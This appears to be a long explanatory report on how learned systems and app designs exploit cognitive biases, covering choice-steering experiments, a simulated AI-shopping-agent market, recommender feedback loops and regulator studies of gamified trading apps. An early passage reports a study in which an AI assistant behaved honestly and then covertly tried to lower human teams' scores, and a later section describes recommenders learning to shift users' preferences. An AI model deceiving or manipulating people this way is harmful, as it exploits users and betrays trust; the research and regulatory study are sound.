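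In a designed system, loss aversion would be a number attached to each user, such as the multiplier L in prospect theory. If L were 2.25 for one investor and 1.2 for another, the app could emphasise avoiding losses in its messages to the first. A reviewer could find that number, and the company could cap or delete it. The network that Dezfouli and colleagues trained has no equivalent of L. What it has learned about people is spread across its weights, so someone looking for a bias has to study how the system behaves.

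Designers can also exploit only the biases that somebody has described, and their designs fail if the description is wrong. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this with simulated choosers that followed Q-learning. When all the target's rewards came first and the other option's came last, as a rule of thumb about first impressions suggests, the choosers picked the target 55% of the time. A schedule fixed in advance and optimised for Q-learning reached 64%, and one that adapted to each chooser reached 70%. Schedules optimised for a different model of choice reached only 53% and 52%.

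Studies with people have produced conflicting results on which approach steers better. *Learning to Lie* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant behaved honestly towards human teams for ten rounds and then tried to lower their scores for the next 15. It used a model of people learned from data against 13 teams and a model based on cognitive theory against 12. The learned model did significantly more damage. The theory-based model did not produce a statistically significant drop in scores, but with so few teams the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

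A hand-written algorithm did about as well as the learned agent on the task with 25 rewards per option. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, based it on a hunch that people like regularity. The algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and broke off the pattern whenever the person tried the other option. It won a competition that Dan and Loewenstein had organised. The 262 people tested with it chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with 70% for a different group tested with the learned agent.

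The hand-written algorithm also hid the other option's rewards on trials when the person seemed committed to the target. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, nevertheless concluded from the competition that schedules based on mathematical models worked best. This is probably because they compared schedules fixed in advance, while the hand-written algorithm reacted to each choice. The learned method was not clearly stronger on this task, but it did not depend on anyone having a hunch about which bias to exploit.

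Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also measured how the steering affected earnings. Under their algorithm, participants as a whole earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random. People who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, and everyone else 24.6. Those who stuck to the pattern therefore won less money, although the difference was 3.4 cents and the two groups may have approached the task differently.

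### Two learners in a simulated market

On a shopping site, the platform and its sellers can each learn which ways of presenting products work. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated such a market to test whether the platform and sellers could come to exploit the same biases without communicating. In the simulation, the biases belong to an AI agent that shops on people's behalf, and the people themselves make no choices and have no biases.

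The simulated agent chooses among six products. It gives a product with quality q and price p the score

U = 0.15q − 0.30p + B

where B adds up the effects of bias, and products with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. B has four channels: position in the list, endorsement badges, descriptions written to appeal to AI systems, and decoys. Affonso set their sizes from earlier studies, including one in which a Claude model picked products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. First place adds 1.30 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 3.7. The best product's advantage over the worst in quality and price raises its odds by only about 6%.

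The platform and the sellers learn by Q-learning over 20,000 rounds. The platform controls the badges, the decoys and how much sellers' bids count in the ranking, and its reward is a commission on the winning seller's bid. Sellers choose how much to bid and how much effort to put into their descriptions, and their reward is profit. Neither reward includes a term for bias. Affonso measures the result by consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When both sides learned, consumer surplus was 37.1% lower than in a market that ranked products by quality and had no manipulation, and it was lower in all 100 runs.

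When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked by quality, consumers gained 9.6%. Better products had larger margins, so their sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions, and the agent's preference for the top of the list favoured good products. In further runs with a fixed ranking rule, sellers' learning harmed consumers only when the ranking ignored quality altogether. The agent's biases were the same throughout, and the ranking rule determined whether they led it to good or bad products.

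Affonso then ran all 16 combinations of the four channels, a factorial test, to see which biases mattered. The results included these:

| Biases switched on | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Position only | −29.4% |
| Endorsement only | −22.1% |
| Decoy only | +0.7% |
| Descriptions only | +10.3% |
| Position and endorsement | −38.8% |
| Position and descriptions | −27.8% |
| All four | −37.1% |

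Position bias did the most damage on its own, and Affonso infers that correcting it would remove nearly 80% of the harm. The table does not support such a precise figure, because the effects of the biases are not additive. Endorsement alone caused consumers a 22.1% loss, so they could still suffer considerable harm in a market without position bias.

Affonso also reports that when the platform and sellers learned together, the harm was 19.7 percentage points greater than the sum of the harms when each learned alone. This excess shrank to 0.7 points when the agent judged only quality and price, which supports the view that the biases drive it. The size of the excess is doubtful, however, because it relies on runs in which only the platform learned. In those runs sellers never bid, and by the payoffs Affonso gives, the platform would have earned nothing no matter what it did. It had no reward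 to learn from, so the 27.0% fall in surplus in those runs can hardly be the effect of learning.

The simulation used a formula with fixed biases in place of real shoppers and language models. Affonso argues that AI agents are easier to exploit than people because the same input produces the same biased choice across millions of purchases, whereas people differ in what sways them. The 37.1% therefore cannot serve as an estimate for people who do their own shopping. When consumers in the simulation overrode half of the agent's recommendations, the harm was smaller, but surplus was still 15.1% lower.

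## How repeated exposure strengthens a bias

In the simulated shopping market, the agent's biases stayed fixed while the platform and the sellers learned to use them. With human users, the effect of a small bias can grow over time in three ways. The system may show more of whatever triggers the bias. The users' beliefs or habits may change. Or users who respond to the trigger may stay while others leave, so the training data increasingly describes those who respond. The literature review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes similar processes as model, individual and sampling feedback loops, terms that come from earlier work by Pagan and colleagues.

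On the alert app, any of these would raise the proportion of opened alerts that report falling shares. No one could tell from the app's totals which was happening, or whether any individual investor had become more biased.

### The mix of items shifts

Let s be the share of an investor's alerts that report falls, a the chance that she opens one of those, and b the chance that she opens any other alert. Suppose that every week the app sets the next week's mix to match the mix of alerts she opened. The new share is

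s′ = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

This rule multiplies the ratio of fall alerts to other alerts by a/b each week. If she opens 30% of fall alerts and 20% of the others, and a fifth of her alerts report falls at the start, the mix changes as follows:

| Week | Alerts that report falls | Alerts she opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 27% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 36% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 46% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 56% | 25.6% |
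| 6 | 65% | 26.5% |
| 11 | 94% | 29.4% |

Her own habits are the same in week 11 as in week 1. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) states more generally that an imbalance in the training data can produce a feedback loop even if preferences never change. The strength of her bias affects only the speed of the change. If she opened 22% of fall alerts instead of 30%, they would still become the majority, but after 15 updates rather than four.

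Fall alerts would not take over if she got bored of them. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, which makes the loop correct itself. Suppose her chance of opening a fall alert drops steadily from 30%, when such alerts are rare, to 10%, when she gets nothing else. The share of fall alerts then settles at 50%, where she is equally likely to open either kind.

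In *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023) simulated a more realistic version of this process. They used a database of 500 million political tweets and copied the network of active users in French political Twitter in autumn 2021. Confirmation bias made the simulated users more likely to share posts close to their own opinions, and negativity bias made them more likely to stop and read negative posts. A ranking model learned from past shares to predict which posts each user would share next.

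Over a simulated month, a version of the ranking model that used only data on the posts' sentiment showed users on average 26% more negative content than a feed that put the newest posts first. In further runs on artificial networks of 25,000 users, the excess appeared whenever users had any negativity bias, and its size hardly depended on how strong the bias was. Users who posted only negative content were more than twice as common among the most influential 1% of users as in the whole population.

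Chavalarias and colleagues also report that some users saw an excess of more than 300%, but ranking by engagement doesn't seem to explain such extreme cases. About 3.1% of users had an exposure ratio above 3.5 with the newest-first feed, compared with 2.6% to 3.6% under the three ranking models. They conclude that recommenders built solely to maximise engagement "necessarily" overexpose people to negativity. That conclusion holds for their simulated users and ranking models, but they had no record of which posts Twitter had displayed and had to assume how people read their feeds.

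### The user changes

A user's beliefs can become fixed even if the system does nothing to encourage it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that someone who discounts bad news can keep choosing a worse option for ever. They call this a confirmation trap. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, such as sources of investment advice. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the user doesn't know.

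The theorem makes three main assumptions. The user chooses by Thompson sampling, which means imagining a plausible success rate for each option, given the evidence so far, and picking the highest. The user also starts out thinking it unlikely that any of the alternatives is nearly perfect. Finally, every success registers as a success, but a failure may register as a success too. The chance that a failure registers as a failure is at most

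C(1 − m)^p

where m is the success rate the user expects from that option, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. The more confident the user is, the less likely bad news is to get through. Under these assumptions, for any option worse than the best one, there is a positive probability that the user picks it in every round and never registers a failure.

To see how this can happen, let C be 1 and p be 2, and take the chance of registering a failure to be exactly at this limit. Suppose the user starts by expecting an option to succeed two-thirds of the time. A failure then has a 1/9 chance of registering. If it registers as a success, the expected rate rises to 3/4, and the next failure has only a 1/16 chance, then 1/25, and so on. Even if the option always fails, the chance that a user who keeps choosing it never notices is

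(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/25)… = 2/3

If p were 1, the chances of registering a failure would be 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, which shrink so slowly that the user would eventually register one. The trap therefore depends on how quickly these chances fall as the user's confidence grows. It also depends on the assumption about the alternatives, because a user who thought one of them might be nearly perfect would keep trying it.

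One simulation gave users four options and measured how far their total reward fell short of what they would have earned by always picking the best one. By round 1,000, the biased user's shortfall was 17 times the unbiased user's. In another simulation, with two options that had success rates of 0.3 and 0.7, users who began very sceptical of the better option got stuck on the worse one in about 79% of runs.

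The theorem doesn't involve a recommender, but a recommender that treated the user's loyalty as a preference would presumably offer even fewer alternatives. Biechy and colleagues note that they have not validated the model on people. The model seems more plausible when results are open to interpretation, such as the quality of advice, than when the user can check them, such as an account balance.

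*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other. The experiments concerned judgements rather than engagement.

A system might also learn to change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content caters to them. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move users towards those preferences.

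Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences shift to suit the content they expect to see. Users with some preferences choose more predictably than others, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. One recommender aimed only at immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement. The researchers scored the items users picked separately against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

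| Preferences used to score the items | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-run one, with items that had no value according to the users' initial preferences. The last column shows the results after the researchers added the other two scores to the long-run recommender's reward. Its engagement fell by about 30%, and it did far better on both scores. That improvement is less surprising because the recommender had been trained on them.

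Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. A shift in preferences is not always harmful, since people can come to like things for good reasons. Users can also resist. In a model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user whose opinion has started to drift can return to the original opinion by steadily consuming less of the recommended content, but in the long run gets no benefit from the platform.

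### Some users stay and others leave

A population can become more responsive to a trigger without any of its members changing. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that new users join in every period. Users differ in a trait the service can see, which determines the quality of their recommendations, q, and in a hidden trait, e, which makes them more or less likely to stay for other reasons. In the model's starting state, q and e are each either 1/4 or 3/4. At the end of a period, a user leaves with probability

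(1 − q)(1 − e)

The population settles when departures of each type equal arrivals. The number of users of a type is then its arrivals divided by its chance of leaving. If the four types arrive in equal numbers, the result is:

| Recommendation quality, q | Hidden trait, e | Chance of leaving | Share of arrivals | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 25% | 56% |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 25% | 19% |
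| 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 25% | 19% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 9/16 | 25% | 6% |

The arithmetic in Ma's model also applies to cognitive biases, though the model is not about them. Suppose a high q means that alerts about falling shares hold the investor's attention. Half of the people who join respond this way, but they make up three-quarters of the users at any time. A model trained on the app's log would therefore overestimate how many newcomers want such alerts. Ma mentions that retention can distort training data in general, but leaves the consequences for future research.

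Ma's main result is that retention can also make A/B tests misleading. In one example, a new algorithm raises quality (q) from 0.25 to about 0.44 for the users it used to serve badly, and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for the rest. A one-period test looks like a success because average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users leaving falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. But in the long run, the service ends up with 3.5% fewer users, and average quality falls to 0.611. The benefit appears quickly among the users who gain, while the slight loss among the most loyal users takes many periods to accumulate.

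A design that exploits a bias could also become harder to replace as the users who dislike it leave. If an app's alarming alerts had already driven those users away, a test of calmer alerts would involve mostly people who had put up with the alarming ones. The calmer alerts might fail the test even if they would have kept many of those who left.

Some groups of users do leave real platforms at higher rates than others. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Nearly half of the listeners who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The logs can't show that poor recommendations drove the niche listeners away, and the two groups differed in musical taste, which is not a cognitive bias.

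Shashidhar and colleagues built a model in which users visit more often after good recommendations and less often after bad ones. They prove that when the majority's share of users passes a threshold, the recommender can serve the minority so badly that the minority disappears from the user base. They also prove that both groups stay if their characteristics differ enough for the recommender to tell them apart.

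### Evidence from deployed systems

Apart from the music logs, the evidence so far comes from proofs, simulations and laboratory experiments. The most direct field evidence that a brief change in exposure can have lasting effects comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which analyses a randomised experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed higher for a random 10% of users. It stopped boosting the videos for each user once one had appeared.

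In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use during the campaign was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost than in the control group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Over the next eight weeks, the mix of recommended videos also differed slightly. Games, for example, made up about 4.07% of recommendations in the boosted group and 3.92% in the control group. The boosted group's figures are averages over all its members, including the more than four-fifths who never received a reminder.

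Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender learned from how people responded to the celebrities. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos gained the most in recommendations, which supports this inference. But the researchers did not observe the model's updates directly, and they can't rule out that the videos made people more attached to the app. They did not test for any cognitive bias or measure whether viewers were worse off.

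By the eighth week after the campaign, the difference in late-night use had shrunk to 3.6%, and the difference in overall use was no longer statistically detectable. Changes in the control group could explain part of the narrowing, because both groups' recommendations depended on shared parts of the model.

*Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (2020), which used logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, reports signs that repeated exposure to similar products reinforced users' interests as measured by clicks, but less so as measured by purchases. One possible reason is that people buy more deliberately than they click, but the logs can't establish this.

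YouTube's recommendations seem to have reduced partisan viewing, although many people expected them to increase it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, trained automated accounts on real viewing histories from 2021 and 2022. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the others picked from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. Across 125 histories, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

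Partisan viewing is not in itself a cognitive bias, and years of recommendations may already have influenced the viewing histories that the accounts copied. A second experiment tested how long past viewing continues to affect recommendations. After accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the history was. They stayed on the homepage longer, especially when the account had watched more of them.

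## Overtrading and the design of trading apps

Trading apps are a good place to look for engagement that harms users, because each trade has a financial cost and a result that can be compared with not trading. It is harder to judge video apps this way, since a viewing log does not show whether an evening of recommended videos was worth the time.

### What a trade costs

Brokers that charge transaction fees or receive payment for order flow earn more when their customers trade more. An FCA review of British trading apps lists transaction fees among their sources of income, along with subscriptions and interest on customers' cash. Subscription income does not depend on how often a customer trades. Trades are also easy to optimise for, because they often follow a message within hours and a short A/B test can count them. A message's effect on a customer's savings takes years to appear and is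 hard to separate from market movements.

Suppose an investor holds £10,000 in shares that earn 6% a year before costs, or £600, and her broker charges £5 per trade. If she trades once a month, she pays £60 a year and keeps £540. The broker then redesigns its app in a way that gets her to trade six times a month, so she pays £360 and keeps £240. Unless the extra trades improve her choice of shares, this sixfold increase in engagement cuts her annual gain by 56%, and the £300 she loses goes to the broker. After ten years at these rates, she would have about £13,200, compared with £17,100 if she had kept trading once a month. At ten trades a month, the fees would equal her entire £600 return.

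Many apps charge no commission, but their customers still pay the spread, the gap between a share's buying price and its lower selling price. A £2,000 trade that loses 0.25 per cent to the spread costs £5, the same as in the example.

Real households' results fit this arithmetic. In Barber and Odean's study of customers of a US discount broker, the average household replaced 75% of its share portfolio each year and earned 16.4%, or 1.5 percentage points less than the market. The households that traded most earned five points less than the average household. Barber and Odean argue that overconfidence can explain both the heavy trading and the poor results. Trading may not have caused the whole gap, since people who trade a lot may also pick different shares. Commissions on today's apps are also low, and the FCA's researchers consider it an open question how much frequent trading still reduces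 returns.

### The FCA's experiment

People who like to trade may choose apps with game-like features, so comparing the users of different apps cannot show what effect the features have. The FCA, which requires firms not to exploit customers' biases, therefore ran a randomised experiment in which 9,140 people in the UK used a simulated trading app. About half of them used trading apps in real life.

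Each participant received 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, and divided them among six companies' shares and three funds. Prices then moved for five minutes, with each minute representing a year. Every asset had the same expected growth of 4% a minute, and past prices could not be used to predict future ones. After the initial allocation, the app charged 2% of the value of each trade. Switching from one asset to another took two trades, so it cost about as much as a simulated year's expected growth. Participants could also leave the trading screen and earn a penny for each short string of letters and numbers they copied out.

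Under these rules, the best plan was to invest everything at the start, then stop trading and copy strings, so the experiment had a clear standard for overtrading, which real markets lack. Even the control group, whose app had no added features, made 13.6 trades on average, more than the nine needed to buy every asset once.

The other four groups each saw one extra feature, and none of these features gave participants information that could improve their trading:

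- Flashing prices turned green or red, with arrows, as prices rose or fell.
- Push notifications popped up every 15 seconds, even over the copying task. They announced, for example, that a company's shares had risen and asked whether it was time to buy or sell.
- A leaderboard compared the participant's returns with those of people from an earlier pilot.
- Points and a prize draw gave participants a 70% chance of 1,000 points for each purchase after the initial allocation. More points meant a better chance of winning £10, but with so many people in the draw, it was worth only about 0.1p to each of them.

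The effects on trading, compared with the control group, were as follows:

| Feature | Number of trades | Shares bought | Riskiest assets' share of trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | +11% | +8% | +3.5 percentage points |
| Points and prize draw | +12% | +7% | +2 percentage points |
| Leaderboard | no significant change | +6% | no significant change |
| Flashing prices | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

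The results for the number of trades are the most reliable, because the researchers chose this measure in advance and used a stricter significance test to account for comparing four features. The 11% and 12% increases amount to about one and a half extra trades per person.

No feature made participants' final portfolios significantly riskier. The control group ended with 30% of its investments in the riskiest assets. Notifications and points did shift trading towards those assets, perhaps because people both bought and sold them more often. The notifications mentioned only companies' shares, never the low-risk funds, so they may have directly steered people towards shares. The prize draw favoured no particular asset, which makes its effect harder to explain. No feature changed how well participants diversified.

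Trading returns did not fall significantly either, although each additional trade was associated with a return 0.1 percentage points lower. The lack of a significant fall is only weak evidence that the extra trades were harmless. One and a half extra trades would be expected to lower returns by about 0.15 points, but random price movements gave returns a standard deviation of 28.6 points. Detecting such a small loss would take hundreds of thousands of people per group, and the experiment had about 1,800.

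All four features did reduce the amount of paid work participants did on the other task. The control group copied 15.1 strings on average, and the features lowered this number by between 1.1 and 3.8, so participants gave up between 8% and 25% of their earnings from that task. Even the flashing prices and the leaderboard had this effect, though they did not significantly raise the number of trades. Despite paying more attention to trading, participants opened the pages on risk and past performance no more often than the control group, and those who saw flashing prices opened them 10% less.

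Flashing prices and the leaderboard raised trading more among people with low financial literacy than among others. Notifications and the prize draw raised trading more among women than among men. Among participants aged 18 to 34, every feature except flashing prices led to a riskier final portfolio. These subgroup findings are less certain than the main ones because only 13% of participants had low financial literacy, or roughly 240 people per group, and because testing many subgroups tends to turn up some differences by chance.

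### Points, leaderboards and lists

An earlier Canadian experiment found a much larger effect from points. *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), reports the experiment, which the regulator ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Each of the 2,430 Canadian participants had $10,000 in play money to trade six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. One group received 100 points for every purchase or sale. Since 1,200 points were worth one cent, a participant who traded every stock every week could earn about eight cents from points, compared with up to $1.70 for a portfolio that did well. The group that received points made 39% more trades than the control group.

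Trading was free in the Ontario experiment, which may be why the increase was more than three times that in the British one. This also makes the result harder to interpret, because making a few extra clicks for a few cents is not obviously a mistake when trades are free. In the British experiment, the extra trades were not worth making, since they cost a participant about 0.08p in expected returns, several times what they could add to the expected prize. Together, the Ontario and FCA results show that a tiny reward can greatly increase trading when it is free, and can still increase it when trades cost money.

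Another group in Ontario saw a list of the most traded stocks. They traded no more often than the control group, but the listed stocks made up 50% of the value they traded, compared with 44% in the control group. Diversification stayed about the same in all groups.

The regulator then tested social features on 3,509 people. The OSC's *Gamification Revisited* reports that a leaderboard reduced the number of trades by 14%. The researchers had predicted an increase because they thought people would trade more to climb the ranking. People in the middle of the leaderboard did trade more than those at the top or bottom, which may partly explain the result. A feed of posts by fictitious traders and the option to copy a "high-performing" trader did not significantly change how often people traded, but they increased the share of trading in promoted stocks by 12% and 18% respectively. A design can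 therefore influence what people buy without affecting the number of trades, and a company that counted only trades would miss this effect.

The same tools can also help investors. In a third experiment, published in 2026, the Ontario regulator found that four game-like features each raised diversification by 3.5% to 4.5% (TradeInformer, *Canadian regulator's study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour*). The FCA cites a French experiment by Broihanne (2023) in which people moved towards whichever portfolios earned badges, risky or safe, even though the badges had no monetary value.

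### Evidence from real accounts

Investors in these experiments played for minutes with pennies at stake. Field studies follow people trading with their own savings, but researchers have less control over other differences between them.

The alerts that Arnold and colleagues studied led customers to take more leverage. The FCA also cites research by Moss (2022), which found that notifications of 5% price moves on Robinhood, an American app known for commission-free trading, raised trading by 25% immediately afterwards. Such an estimate must separate the effect of the alert from that of the price move, since a 5% move would attract some traders anyway. Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican (2021) avoided this problem by running an experiment with unpredictable prices, so the notifications contained no useful information. Some participants rightly ignored them, while others sold after a run of rises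 or bought after a run of falls, as if prices were bound to reverse.

Lists of stocks on a home screen can lead many investors into the same shares at once. *Attention-induced trading and returns*, a 2022 study by Barber, Odean and two colleagues that the OSC cites, found that the stocks Robinhood users bought most heavily each day had abnormal returns of −4.7% on average over the next 20 days, meaning that they did that much worse than expected. The finding concerns which stocks investors buy and when, so investors could suffer these losses without trading often. A study of customers at two German banks found no effect on returns from displaying "top movers" prominently. Those customers were 45 on average and had nine years' experience, and the OSC suggests that younger and less experienced investors may be more susceptible.

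Product recommendations have a similar effect on purchases. *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors* (Zhu, He and Hu, 2023) analysed the purchases of 12,441 people who bought mutual funds through a large e-commerce platform in 2015 and 2016. When someone looked at a fund, the platform displayed the five funds of the same type with the highest returns over the past year. The study compared funds ranked third to fifth, which were on the list, with those ranked sixth to eighth, which just missed it. Because the two groups were so similar, a sudden difference in sales at the cut-off probably came from the recommendation. Being on the list raised purchases by 5.6%.

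The paper reports that buyers of recommended funds earned 0.89 basis points less. Taken literally, that is 89p on an investment of £10,000, so the direction of the finding matters more than its size. The shortfall was statistically significant only among investors with low incomes, little education and high debts, whose purchases also responded most to the recommendations. Investors spent about a minute less looking at each fund before buying a recommended one. But part of the shortfall may come from the ranking, because funds at the top of a list of past returns tend to do less well afterwards. The annual returns of the recommended funds dropped by 23 percentage points over the next three months, compared with 14 for the others.

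The largest comparison of app users covers 176,159 real investment accounts in the UK. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025), in *Playing the market*, an FCA paper, sorted several of the country's biggest trading apps by how many engagement features they had. They then examined seven months of trading between November 2021 and November 2022:

| Measure | Apps with 0–1 features | Apps with 5 or more features |
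|---|---|---|
| Median trades per month | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Mean trades per month | 1 | 15 |
| Accounts averaging ten or more trades a month | 1.2% | 16% |
| Median time on the app per month | 12 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Median peak portfolio | £13,348 | £1,255 |

The typical user of a feature-heavy app made seven times as many trades as the typical user of a plain one, but still traded less than once a month. A minority of heavy traders accounts for the high average. Across all the apps, people who traded more than once a day had realised returns lower by 7% of their income over the period, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and how long the account had been open.

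After the same adjustments, users of feature-heavy apps were also 4.8 percentage points more likely than users of plain apps to suffer a large loss. The researchers defined this as more than 2% of income, or £426 over the seven months for the median investor. Yet users of apps with two to four features had fewer large losses than users of plain apps, perhaps because their portfolios were so small.

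The 4.8-point difference in large losses shrank to 0.8 points when Gathergood and colleagues adjusted for cryptoassets and contracts for difference (CFDs), which only the feature-heavy apps offered. CFDs are bets on price movements, often with high leverage.

The meaning of that result depends on why people bought these products. If they chose an app because they wanted to trade CFDs, its badges and notifications explain little of what they lost. If the badges and notifications drew them into CFDs, the adjusted figure leaves out part of the harm it is meant to measure. The data could not show which was the case, and the researchers warn against reading their results as evidence that the features caused the losses.

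### Fixed features and learned ones

Designers chose every feature in these studies in advance, and people in the same group or on the same page generally saw the same thing. None of the studies tested an algorithm that had learned which alert, badge or prize to show. The fund platform came closest because it updated its recommendations automatically, but it used one simple rule for everybody. Zhu and colleagues explain that regulations in China and the United States allow such platforms to recommend funds to individuals only through a registered adviser.

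The experiments show the options a system would have if it selected designs by engagement. A team that ran the FCA's five versions as an A/B test and counted trades would probably have kept the prize draw or the notifications. If the team had measured attention instead, it might have kept all four features. Neither measure would include the money participants gave up by copying fewer strings. The same process would have discarded Ontario's leaderboard, which its designers had expected to encourage trading.

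A system that adapted to each user could produce more trades than any single feature. The FCA's leaderboard did not significantly raise trading overall, but it did among people with low financial literacy. If that difference is real, a bandit algorithm rewarded for trades could learn from similar users' responses to show the leaderboard to those people and try something else on the rest. The extra trades could then be concentrated among people who are less able to judge the cost. This is an inference from the subgroup results, and no published trial in this evidence tests it on investors.

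Brokers could use data they already collect to test how their features affect customers' trading and returns. Gathergood and colleagues asked the firms in their study for any such tests, but none had run any by the end of 2022. The OSC has since urged firms to run their own A/B tests and to measure outcomes, such as diversification, as well as activity.

### Access and enjoyment

Defenders of trading apps can argue that many users might otherwise not invest at all. The Paypers' *FCA publishes findings from its trading apps review* reports that 1.6 million British adults used a trading app, according to the FCA's 2024 survey, and almost half of them were aged 18 to 34. In the worked example, the investor who trades six times a month still gains £240 a year, whereas she would gain nothing by leaving her money in an account that paid no interest. Gathergood and colleagues add that some people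 might otherwise turn to online gambling, where losses are far greater.

This reply is a better defence of the app than of the features that increase trading. An app can be cheap and easy to use without a prize draw, and the investor would keep £540 if she could trade once a month without being prompted to trade more. The reply is stronger if people start investing because of the features. The FCA's experiment could not test that, because every participant had already been given an account and money to invest.

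Some people also trade because they enjoy it, and for them the extra £300 a year may be the price of a hobby. Participants in the experiment may likewise have preferred watching prices to copying strings of letters, and given up a few pennies for a more interesting five minutes. If the standard is what investors would choose for themselves, frequent trading is not a mistake for those who enjoy it and know the cost.

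Many investors probably do not know how much trading can cost them. Barber and Odean suggest that overconfidence leads people to trade, and someone who trades for that reason expects to make money and has not agreed to pay for entertainment. In a survey for the FCA, half of the people who had bought high-risk investments without advice did not see losing some money as a potential risk. Costs are also easy to overlook. The FCA's simulated app told participants about the 2% fee once, before they could trade further, and did not show them after each trade what they had paid, a design the researchers had copied from real apps.

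## Loss aversion and home bias in investing

Loss aversion and home bias can cost an investor money even if she hardly ever trades. She might keep most of her savings in cash because falling prices upset her so much, or buy shares only in companies from her own country. She pays no fee for either choice and no statement lists the loss, so it becomes visible only when someone compares her portfolio with one she could have held instead.

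An app tuned on engagement could work through either bias in four steps:

| Step | Loss aversion | Home bias |
|---|---|---|
| What the app observes | Which price alerts she opens and when she logs in | Which funds she looks at, buys and keeps |
| What it learns to show | News of falling prices | Domestic and well-known companies |
| What she does | Checks more often and retreats to safer assets | Buys more of what she already owns |
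| What it costs her | Lower returns over decades | More risk for the same expected return |

For loss aversion, there is fairly good evidence that frequently checking investments and making decisions about them changes what people hold, but much less evidence that news of losses keeps them engaged.

### How often investors look

Shares fall on almost as many days as they rise, but over longer periods gains become much more common. Suppose shares return 7% a year on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) of 16%. If returns follow a normal distribution and each day is independent of the last, the chance of a loss over t years is

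Φ(−7t / 16√t) = Φ(−0.4375√t)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This gives 33% for a year and 49% for one of the year's 252 trading days. The average return grows in proportion to time, but volatility grows only with its square root, so over a single day the noise almost hides the growth.

A loss-averse investor therefore has a worse time the more often she looks. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler named this combination of loss aversion and short-term evaluation myopic loss aversion in 1995. To see its size, suppose she counts every loss double. That is close to the average person's weighting, which Brown, Imai and colleagues put at between 1.8 and 2.1 in a meta-analysis. Her "felt return" is then the average gain minus twice the average loss, in percentage points:

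| How often she looks | Looks that show a loss | Felt return per look | Felt return over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trading day | 49% | −0.36 | −91 |
| Every month | 45% | −0.98 | −12 |
| Every year | 33% | +3.5 | +3.5 |

The investment is the same in every row. If she judges shares by how she feels when she checks them, she will want to own them only if she checks once a year.

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea in 1997 with a game that many later experiments copied. In each of nine rounds, participants decided how much of a new sum to bet. The bet had a one-third chance of winning 250% and a two-thirds chance of losing everything, so it gained 17% on average. One group decided and saw the result every round, while the other decided for three rounds at a time and saw the three results together. Three equal bets lose money overall only 30% of the time, compared with 67% for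 a single bet, because one win outweighs two losses. As the theory predicts, the group that saw results less often bet more.

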